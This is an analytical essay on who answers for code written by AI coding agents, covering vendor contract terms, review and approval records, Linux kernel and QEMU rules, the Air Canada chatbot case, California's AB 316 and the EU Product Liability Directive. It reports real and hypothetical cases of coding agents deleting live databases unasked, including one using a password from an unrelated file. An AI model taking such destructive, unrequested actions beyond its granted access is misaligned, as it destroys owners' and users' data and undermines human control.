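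A company could avoid both errors by having its tools record AI use automatically and by judging engineers on their work, not on how they produced it. It could also hide the label from reviewers and show it only to whoever investigates a failure. That would protect the author from prejudice, but reviewers would lose the information that helped the developers in Tang's study find and repair faults.

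## Who must check agent-written code under tool contracts and project rules

A company needs someone to check its code before customers depend on it, even if it has perfect records of who wrote that code. Companies that sell coding tools assign this job to their own customers, and projects such as the Linux kernel assign it to whoever submits the change. Software teams' records rarely show whether anyone checked the code, and some reviewers lack both the time and the authority to do it properly.

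### The terms of the tools

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. The basic terms hardly varied. Customers receive whatever rights the vendor has in the tool's output, and they become responsible for whether that output is correct and lawful, no matter how much the tool did by itself. The bookshop is as responsible for a job an agent rewrote overnight as for a single line Marta accepted from a suggestion.

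Replit's customers must cover losses that Replit suffers because of their use of the platform, and Cursor's customers must defend the company against certain legal claims. Anthropic limits its liability to the amount the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI protects business customers against some claims over output, but not if they switched off or ignored the relevant safety features.

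Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, read more recent terms, which they archived in August 2026:

| Terms | What the customer must do |
|---|---|
| **Cursor** | Evaluate every suggestion and bear the risks of using it (clause 1.4). Customers who switch on automatic execution must also provide safeguards, testing and monitoring, and accept the risk of outages and data loss (clause 1.7). |
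| **GitHub, individual users** | Review, test and validate output before using it. |
| **GitHub, enterprise customers** | No stated duty to check output. They are solely responsible for agents they build themselves. |
| **Anthropic, consumers** | Confirm the accuracy of outputs and actions independently before relying on them. |
| **Anthropic, businesses** | Evaluate whether outputs suit their purpose. |

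Cursor's clause 1.7 is the only one in the collection that deals with an AI running code on its own. It nearly fits the loss at PocketOS, although this version of the terms dates from almost four months after the deletion. Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but under the clause the customer bears the risk if such protection fails.

The difference between GitHub's terms for individuals and for enterprises is odd, because enterprises probably run more agents. Enterprises may still have to check the code these agents write. Farrag and Saber point out that general law can impose a duty that a contract leaves out, and they did not collect the Microsoft terms that GitHub's enterprise terms refer to.

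Vendors have a good reason for the basic rule, because GitHub cannot know that an entry is missing from the bookshop's settings file, and the bookshop can find out. This reason is strongest when a tool suggests code and a programmer decides whether to use it. It is weaker when the vendor's own agent decides what to do, and weaker still when the vendor also supplies the check. One Cursor product approves low-risk pull requests by itself, up to a risk threshold the customer sets in advance, yet under clause 1.4 the customer remains responsible for evaluating the code. Farrag and Saber see no strict contradiction, since people can remain responsible for a task they delegate, but the customer then carries the risk of Cursor's mistakes in both writing and checking the code.

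The "user" in these contracts is usually a company. The terms move responsibility from the vendor to the bookshop, but not to Owen, so a manager who wants to blame him needs some other basis. Because the contracts are between a vendor and its customer, whether they affect anyone else who suffers a loss is a separate legal question.

### What an approval records

Suppose Marta had given the clean-up job to Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent. Farrag and Saber traced what GitHub's documentation describes at each step from the task to deployment. In the bookshop, the trail would look roughly like this:

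| Step | Who acts | What remains | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Marta | An issue assigned to the agent | Whether she thought about a missing setting |
| **Branch and commits** | The agent, with Marta listed as co-author | Signed commits, linked to a log of the agent's session | Whether Marta read the code |
| **Pull request** | The agent | The pull request | Whether anyone looked at the draft |
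| **Automated tests** | Someone with write access allows them to run | The test run | Whether that person read the code first |
| **Review** | Owen | His comments, if he submits any | Whether he read the parts he did not comment on |
| **Approval** | Owen, since Marta cannot approve work she requested | His approval | What he checked |
| **Merge** | A person | The merge | Whether that person checked anything or relied on Owen |
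| **Deployment** | Named reviewers, if the shop has set this up | Their approval | Whether they compared the settings files |

When the baskets disappear, an investigator can establish that the agent wrote the job, Marta requested it and Owen approved it, but not whether Owen read it. His approval would look the same whether he studied the code for 40 minutes or clicked the button after five seconds. The contracts require someone to check the code. Farrag and Saber found that every record in the documentation shows that somebody took some action, but none shows that anybody made that check.

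They overstate the problem when they conclude that after seven months nobody could tell who had endorsed a change. The pull request's page normally still shows who approved it. Their conclusion rests on GitHub's audit log, which keeps events for 180 days and does not distinguish an approval from a review that only comments. Even on the first day, though, an investigator has no evidence of what the approver looked at.

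An approval has only ever shown that a colleague was willing to let the change through, even when people wrote all the code. Farrag and Saber cite a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird of 570 review comments at Microsoft, only 14% of which concerned defects. Most of the comments did other things, such as suggesting tidier code. Farrag and Saber also cite research on three open-source projects in which components that had received little discussion in review had more defects after release.

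The approver may no longer be a person. Cursor's product records its decision as an approval. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could let Copilot's review tool approve changes too, though the option is off by default. GitHub's log has a field that marks actions by agents, but a Cursor automation can run under the account of whoever set it up. Farrag and Saber found nothing to confirm that GitHub would mark the automation's approvals as an agent's. Owen's name could therefore appear on the approval of a change he had never opened.

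Data from real projects supports this. Farrag and Saber cite Peralta and colleagues, who read 717 agent pull requests by hand from a collection that people had supposedly reviewed. They found no visible interaction in 5.5% of the merged requests. Because reading leaves no trace, someone may still have read those changes carefully.

A company could require reviewers to write down what they checked, but a new test is better evidence, because a hurried reviewer can write "checked error handling" as easily as click a button. If Owen adds a test that runs the job with a blank setting, it will stay in the code base, show that somebody considered the problem, and catch the same mistake next time.

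### The Linux kernel's rules

Developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accept AI-assisted code. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, sets one firm limit by barring AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line. A person must add this line to every contribution to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence.

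The certificate concerns where code came from, and someone could truthfully sign it for code that doesn't work. The kernel's rules therefore also require the human submitter to review all the AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

A signature is no better than an approval as proof that someone reviewed the code, but the Linux kernel's developers can test whether the review happened. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, part of the kernel's documentation, requires contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. Maintainers, who are each in charge of part of the kernel, can ask for a fuller explanation or extra testing. Bluffing through their questions is much harder than adding a signature line to an email. Maintainers may reject code without a detailed review if the contributor cannot defend it.

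The developers had more trouble deciding how to record AI help, and they changed the rule twice in 2026. The Linux kernel documentation for version 7.0 called for an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the model version. In July Christian Brauner proposed shortening this to "Assisted-by: LLM" (for large language model), because the names gave software companies free advertising. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, circulated the proposal and noted that at least one maintainer was removing the lines before accepting patches. By September the developers had adopted the shorter form in the documentation.

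In October Sasha Levin proposed abolishing the line. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes made so far for version 7.3 carried it, although developers believed that AI use was much more widespread. Many contributors hadn't heard of the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, supported the proposal, though in July he had opposed a similar one in the mailing-list thread *Documentation* because he wanted a signal for how to review a patch. By early November the published rules no longer included the requirement.

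LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI-generated code introduced them. This is partly right. The guidelines still ask contributors to describe their tools, but the maintainers want this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Commits no longer carry a line labelling AI use, so someone investigating a defect years later would have to find that email. But most AI-assisted changes never had the label, so anyone who had used it to compare failure rates would have counted much of the AI's work as human, as would the company whose developers disclosed only a fifth of their AI-written changes.

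Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejected restrictions on AI in general. He suggested sarcastically that developers should also give up compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, to prove that they understand their work. The comparison overstates AI's reliability, since programmers rarely need to check a compiler's output. But his main point doesn't depend on the comparison. He wants developers to understand what they submit, whichever tools they use, and the rules still require that.

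In June 2025 QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware in software, adopted a stricter policy than Linux's, declining any contribution believed to contain AI-generated code. Like Linux, QEMU relies on the Developer Certificate of Origin, but the project reasoned that contributors could not credibly certify code whose copyright status was so unclear. The ban spares reviewers the work of judging AI code as long as contributors obey it. Contributors who break it have a strong reason to hide that they used AI, so a reviewer may read an agent's code without knowing it. Linux's rule can't stop people from lying either, but its contributors have less to lose by disclosing their use of AI.

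### A division by zero

Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, uses a hypothetical failure to distinguish writing code from being responsible for it. A developer asks a model for a new feature in a university's enrolment system. The model's code contains the expression 1 / 0, which no computer can evaluate. The developer skims the change and approves it. Later, when a student tries to enrol, the program reaches that expression and fails.

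Camargo argues that the model wrote the expression and that the developer did not become its author by approving it. But this only identifies who produced the error. Someone also had to review the change, someone could have stopped the release, and someone now has to restore the service and explain the failure to the student. These may be four different people. Camargo argues that to hold any of them responsible, an investigator needs a relevant contribution, a duty that applied to that person, and evidence that connects the two.

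The developer in the example meets all three requirements. They contributed by approving the change, they had a duty to review it, and the evidence is an obvious error in the change they had open on the screen. The AI did write the change, but that is no defence against the charge that the developer didn't read it.

Camargo chose an easy case, because anyone who reads 1 / 0 can see it is wrong. The bookshop case is harder, because the clean-up job looked reasonable and went wrong only in combination with a settings file that Owen may never have seen. He had the same duty as Camargo's developer and gave the same approval, but he deserves much less blame for missing the fault.

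Developers seem to accept in principle that they must check agent-written code. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) reports a survey of 242 people, conducted in August and September 2026. Nearly all of them agreed that developers need to be held accountable for an agent's mistakes. Those who used agents also overwhelmingly agreed that an error in generated code could come from the agent, the human or both. However, people accept responsibility more easily in a survey than after an outage. The sample is also not representative, since the researchers recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany.

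### Whether the person who merges should answer for the change

Many developers would go further and say that whoever merges a change should answer for it. The argument goes like this:

1. Somebody must answer for every change that reaches customers.
2. An agent cannot, because it can't compensate anyone or be held to a promise.
3. The vendor does not know the system and has refused responsibility in its terms.
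4. The person who merges the change takes the final decision and could refuse.
5. Anyone who could have refused a harmful change, but accepted it, should answer for the harm.
6. So the person who merges the change should answer for it.

A practical advantage of this argument is that one person is responsible before anything goes wrong. When many people are involved, Marta can assume that Owen will read the code while Owen assumes that Marta already has. If one of them knows they will have to answer for the merge, that person has a strong reason to read it.

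The third premise is the first weak point. A vendor's refusal to accept responsibility shows only what its customers agreed to, which doesn't settle whether it deserves blame. The premise also goes straight from the vendor to an individual and leaves out the individual's employer, which in many failures is the best candidate for blame because it hired too few reviewers or never tested its backups.

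The fourth and fifth premises assume that the person could have found the fault and refused the change. How often this is true depends on how much code there is to read. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who spent a median of about three hours a week on review. Over the next five years, 47% expected to spend more time on it and 23% expected to spend less. Several thought AI would give them far more code to read.

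Suppose Owen can carefully read 300 lines an hour. In three hours he can read 900 lines, or about 17 changes of 52 lines, the typical size of a person's change in Kraishan's data. Claude Code's typical change had 495 lines, so he could not quite finish two in the same time. Reading 17 would take him 28 hours. If the shop expects him to merge all 17 anyway, he can either refuse most of the work, which he is formally free to do, or approve code he hasn't read.

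Pressure to work faster makes refusing harder. In Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, an unnamed senior engineer in Silicon Valley says features he generated with Claude Code crashed his company's product twice. His boss told him he would be fired if it happened again. The engineer says he had never had such quality problems before, and that it was tempting to skip careful review, especially when he and his colleagues were all trying to work ten times as fast.

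This is one anonymous account, told only from the engineer's side, so it is not evidence that such threats are common. Newport is also sceptical of claims about AI and was making a case. The engineer doesn't come across as a pure scapegoat, because he had chosen to write all his code through Claude Code and admits that review is easy to skip. But if everyone at the company was trying to work ten times as fast, skipping review was a predictable result, and dismissing him would have left the next engineer under the same pressure. The threat may have worked, since he has gone back to writing most of his code by hand. Amazon's engineers also described pressure to use AI, with a weekly target.

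Even with plenty of time, a reviewer can read a change until it seems right and still not understand it well enough to predict when it will fail. A commenter on Newport's post, a former manager who had returned to programming, used Claude to fix a bug in an unfamiliar part of a project. He spent several days reading the code, asked for adjustments, and got the fix through a strict review. A week later he could barely explain it to his own manager. He had done more checking than most contracts could reasonably demand, but he would still have been in trouble with a kernel maintainer.

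The argument also assumes that a person merges the code. If Cursor approves a change below the risk threshold and the project merges approved changes automatically, nobody makes a final decision about it. The person who set the threshold can answer for setting it too high, but hardly for a particular line of code. Farrag and Saber cite Romanchuk and Bondar, who call such a situation a "responsibility vacuum", in which nobody has both the authority to make a decision and the capacity to make it properly.

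Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "answer for". The argument is convincing if the phrase means that the person who merges the code must explain what they did, help with the repair and admit it if they did not read the code. A reviewer can owe that much without having done anything wrong. The argument is much less convincing if the phrase means that this person deserves the blame, because blame depends on what they could have noticed and prevented.

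### What a reviewer needs

A company that wants to blame reviewers for what they miss has to give them authority, time and information. Authority means that Owen can refuse a change, or send it back in smaller pieces, without his manager overruling him or marking him down for slowing the team. Written kernel rules let maintainers reject a contribution outright and put the burden on the contributor to convince them. An employee whose performance review counts merged changes has much less power to refuse, whatever the company's rules are.

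Review time has to grow with the amount of code. A company that triples its pull requests can hire more reviewers, limit how many changes an agent may open, or require less review for changes whose failure would do little harm. The last option is reasonable for a page of help text but reckless for a job that deletes customers' data. Whoever decides that a kind of change needs no human review should answer for that decision, since no reviewer had a chance to object.

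Besides seeing the changed lines, Owen needs to know what Marta asked for, which parts an agent wrote, what the tests covered and what the production settings look like. Some of this is in the agent's session log, but the log helps only if he can open it and has time to read it. In the bookshop, a list of the settings the job depends on would have helped him more than another hour with the code.

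If Owen approves code that divides by zero even though the shop provides all three, the shop can fairly blame him. If it gives him 28 hours of reading and three hours to do it, the managers who set that workload deserve most of the blame for what he misses. He should still tell them that he is approving code he hasn't read, if he can do so without risking his job.

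## What the law says when a defendant points to the AI

A contract can settle whether a vendor or its customer bears the risk, but people outside the contract may also sue, and the defendant may then try to blame the AI. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have made that defense harder to use. Recovering losses is still not easy, and a business that suffers a loss because of a coding agent may get little from anyone.

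### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

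According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The argument covered human staff too, so Air Canada wasn't singling out the AI. People often say the airline claimed that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but that was how Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, described what the argument amounted to. Air Canada gave no reason for its position, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission".

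He answered that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone misleading information that they reasonably rely on and lose money as a result. In his view, customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

Rivers also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he didn't explain what reasonable care would have involved. The airline had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked, so he seems to have inferred carelessness mainly from the wrong answer. A company that could show that it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence.

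He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision contains two addition errors of C$10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage, so by its own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.

The decision has little authority as a precedent. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and Business Law Today points out that it is not a court. Neither side seems to have had a lawyer, since Moffatt appeared alone and an employee represented the airline. The airline also failed to produce the contract terms it relied on. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes the result as a small step from earlier law, under which people were already liable for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

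### The defence that California removed

California has put a similar answer into a statute. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The wording covers everyone from the company that trained a model to the business that used it. It isn't limited to chatbots or physical injury, although the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, had harms other than lost data in mind. In her office's press release, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she referred to cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves.

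The defendant keeps every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to a machine-made summary by AGORA, a collection of AI laws, defendants may also introduce evidence that other people or companies were at fault. If an agent deleted a company's data and the company's customers sued, the arguments would divide roughly like this:

| What a defendant might argue | Does the law allow it? |
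|---|---|
| The agent deleted the data by itself. | No |
| A disk had already failed, so the data was lost anyway. | Yes, because it concerns causation |
| Nobody could have expected the agent to use a password from an unrelated file. | Probably, because it concerns foreseeability |
| The hosting company provided no way to undo a deletion. | Yes, because it concerns someone else's fault |

The argument about the password comes close to the one that California removed. A defendant who may not say "the AI acted on its own" can still say "we could not have foreseen what the AI did", and judges will have to decide how to distinguish the two. The foreseeability argument gets weaker with each publicised accident. After the deletions at Replit's customer and PocketOS, a company would struggle to persuade a court that it could not have foreseen an agent deleting a database.

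The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted" and says that some AI developers had tried to use the defence. The ban may change few results because the defence was already weak. An AI is not a legal person and has no money, and Rivers rejected Air Canada's argument without a special statute.

Still, the law blocks what Nissenbaum called "the computer as scapegoat", at least in court. But the person suing must prove the rest of the case as before. California's general rule, quoted in the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". A customer who sues for negligence must show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss.

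The law also doesn't stop a defendant from unfairly blaming another person. In the mock-jury experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, some people who learned that the AI could not bear fault shifted its share of the blame to the user or the victim. A real jury in California could do the same, since the defendant may still blame both.

### The European Union's product rules

The European Union has gone further for consumers, who will not have to show that anyone was careless. Its Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The text originally gave the date as 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules unless a later update changes them so much that they count as new.

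The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), cited here in the text prepared for adoption, treats software as a product. Its recitals, which explain the rules, say this includes AI systems and software that customers use online without installing it. The company that develops the software counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on it. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a business.

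A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can expect or that the law requires. An app that is merely slow or ugly is not defective in this sense. A court must consider the product's foreseeable uses, including some kinds of misuse. A manufacturer can't make an unsafe product safe by listing its dangers in the instructions. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm, which rules out much the same excuse as California's law.

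Most countries still allow a related defence, in which a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. What the company itself knew doesn't matter. The maker of a coding agent could hardly use this defence for the agent's tendency to delete things, because customers have described that tendency in public.

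The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That is difficult for someone who cannot see the code, so a court must presume a defect in three situations:

- The company fails to hand over relevant evidence when it has a duty to.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

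If the claimant proves a defect and the damage is typical of that kind of defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how it works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

None of this requires a claimant, such as a consumer suing over a defective app, to know who or what wrote the faulty code. Bluesky's critics could not have found that out.

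Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property used only for work is excluded, and so is any data used for work, even if the owner also uses it privately. If a faulty program ruins a laptop that a teacher uses both privately and for work, she can claim for the laptop but not for the lesson plans stored on it.

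The directive does not cover money lost without any of these kinds of damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses, and that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer. The directive also does not cover leaks of personal data, so people in the position of Tea's users would have to rely on privacy law.

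Within these limits, the company cannot reduce its liability to an injured person by contract or by showing that a third party was also at fault. But a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was careless, for example by ignoring a security update.

### How many countries are ready

Each of the 27 member states must put the directive's rules into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's review from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven were at an earlier stage, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress.

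Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the necessary law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*), and the law takes effect on 9 December. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

The delay matters because an individual generally can't sue a private company under a directive alone. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an Austrian consumer may have a weaker claim than a German one until Austria puts the directive into national law.

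Januschewsky, who has worked in communications since 1989, has a personal interest in the subject because he builds his own tools with Claude Code and plans to begin testing his first app for other users in mid-December. He thinks the new rules matter more than the EU's AI Act to small firms that build software. Someone who sells a vibe-coded app is its manufacturer, with the same strict liability as a large company, and cannot avoid that liability by saying that Claude wrote the code.

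### A deleted database and three people who want their money back

Suppose a company called Harbour sells booking software to hotels. Its coding agent, from an outside vendor, deletes the live database during an unrelated task, much as happened at PocketOS, and Harbour has no recent backup. The agent and Harbour's software are both new enough to fall under the directive.

Harbour spends €40,000 rebuilding its data. One of its customers, a hotel, loses €3,000 in bookings. Lena, a guest, finds her room taken and pays €60 more to stay elsewhere. She also pays €90 to recover the holiday photos she had stored in Harbour's app.

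| Loss | Under a contract | For negligence | Under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harbour's €40,000** | Perhaps a few hundred euros from the vendor | Probably little | Nothing |
| **The hotel's €3,000** | From Harbour, up to any limit in its terms | Doubtful | Nothing |
| **Lena's €60 for a room** | From the hotel | Doubtful | Nothing |
| **Lena's €90 for her photos** | Perhaps from Harbour | Possible | From Harbour or the vendor, if its product was defective |

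Harbour has lost the most but has a weak claim. If it has paid the vendor €600 and the terms limit liability to that amount, it can recover at most 1.5% of its loss. It could argue, as Moffatt did, that it relied on a misleading statement, such as an advertisement for guardrails that didn't work. But if the terms required Harbour to check everything the agent did, the vendor would reply that relying on the advertisement was unreasonable.

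Courts in many places, including California, restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and they may disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The vendor would also blame Harbour for the missing backup. If a court found Harbour 70% at fault, Harbour's claim would shrink to €12,000, and the limit in the contract might then reduce that to €600. California's law would stop the vendor from arguing that the agent had acted autonomously, but none of these defences depends on that argument.

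The hotel should claim against Harbour first. If Harbour promised to keep the hotel's bookings safe, it broke that promise, even though an agent deleted them. How much the hotel recovers depends on Harbour's own terms, which may be as restrictive as the vendor's. The hotel has no contract with the vendor, so the vendor's limit on liability wouldn't normally apply to it. But to claim against the vendor, the hotel would have to prove carelessness and overcome the restrictions on recovering financial loss. The directive doesn't help even if one person owns the hotel, because the bookings are business data.

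Lena can claim the €60 from the hotel, which had agreed to give her a room. The hotel can then try to add that amount to its claim against Harbour.

Her photos are different because they are private data. If Harbour had kept a copy and restored them free of charge, she would have no loss to claim for. It did not, so the directive could give her the full €90. Who owes it depends on how the photos disappeared. If the agent had written a faulty clean-up job like the one at the bookshop, and the job had become part of Harbour's app, Lena could argue that the app was defective and claim from Harbour as its manufacturer.

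In this case, however, the agent sent a command directly to the database. Harbour's app may have worked as designed, and the directive does not cover services as such, so Harbour could argue that it ran its service badly but did not supply a defective product. Lena could reply that an app is unsafe if one command can destroy everything its users have stored.

The guest might also claim from the vendor. The agent is itself a product, and she can claim without having bought it. A deletion that nobody asked for looks like a defect, and neither Harbour's carelessness nor its contract would reduce what the vendor owed her. This would be a new kind of claim, and a court might decide that the agent was safe enough for a customer who restricted its access properly. If she won, she would recover her full €90 from the vendor, while the company that lost €40,000 would get at most €600.

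### If a person had deleted the data

If faulty code in Harbour's app caused the loss, it would make almost no difference whether a programmer or an AI agent had written it. Harbour would still owe the hotel what it had promised, and Lena would have the same claim for her photos. A customer who sues over a failure does not have to settle the debate about vibe coding.

Because an AI agent deleted the database, Lena can claim against the agent's vendor as well as Harbour. If an employee had typed the command, there would be no vendor to claim against.

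However, negligence may be easier to prove when a human made the mistake. An employer is generally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, so the hotel could rely on the employee's mistake even if the managers had done everything right. An AI agent cannot be careless in the legal sense, so the hotel would have to show that a person was careless, such as whoever gave the agent too much access or neglected the backups.

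Usually there would be a careless person to find, and at Harbour the missing backup is an obvious place to start looking. But even if Harbour had limited the agent's access, required approval for deletions and tested its backups every week, the agent could still have destroyed the data through a flaw that nobody knew about. California's law would then prevent Harbour from blaming the agent, but the hotel would still have to show that someone had been careless. Judges could fill this gap by treating an agent's acts as the company's own, as Rivers did with the chatbot's words.

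Winning a claim is also of little use if the defendant can't pay. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their insurance covers the directive's wider liability, including for lost data, and to read the exclusions closely. A firm the size of Harbour could fail after one weekend of heavy losses if its policy excluded what its agent did, and the hotel would then recover little or nothing even if Harbour were clearly liable.

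### Proposals to make developers pay

Several members of the US Congress want people outside the contract to be able to claim compensation from AI developers. The most direct proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It was not law in early December 2026. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis took the opposite approach in the RISE Act of 2025, which would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to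 list training data* (2025).

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European Union lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI. One Green member of the European Parliament compared AI to household products, saying that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative.

The SAFE AI draft could help the hotel, which never agreed to the vendor's terms and may be unable to prove that anyone was careless. It would probably not help Harbour, because a developer's own customer is not normally a third party. Much would depend on the final wording, including whether lost bookings count as harm and whether "developer" means the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent, or both.

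There is a good argument for making developers pay. Only they can retrain a model that deletes things without being asked, and they can spread the cost across all their customers. But a developer doesn't control how much access a customer gives an agent or whether that customer keeps backups. If the developer had to pay for the whole loss, Harbour would pay nothing for its own carelessness unless the developer could recover a share from it.
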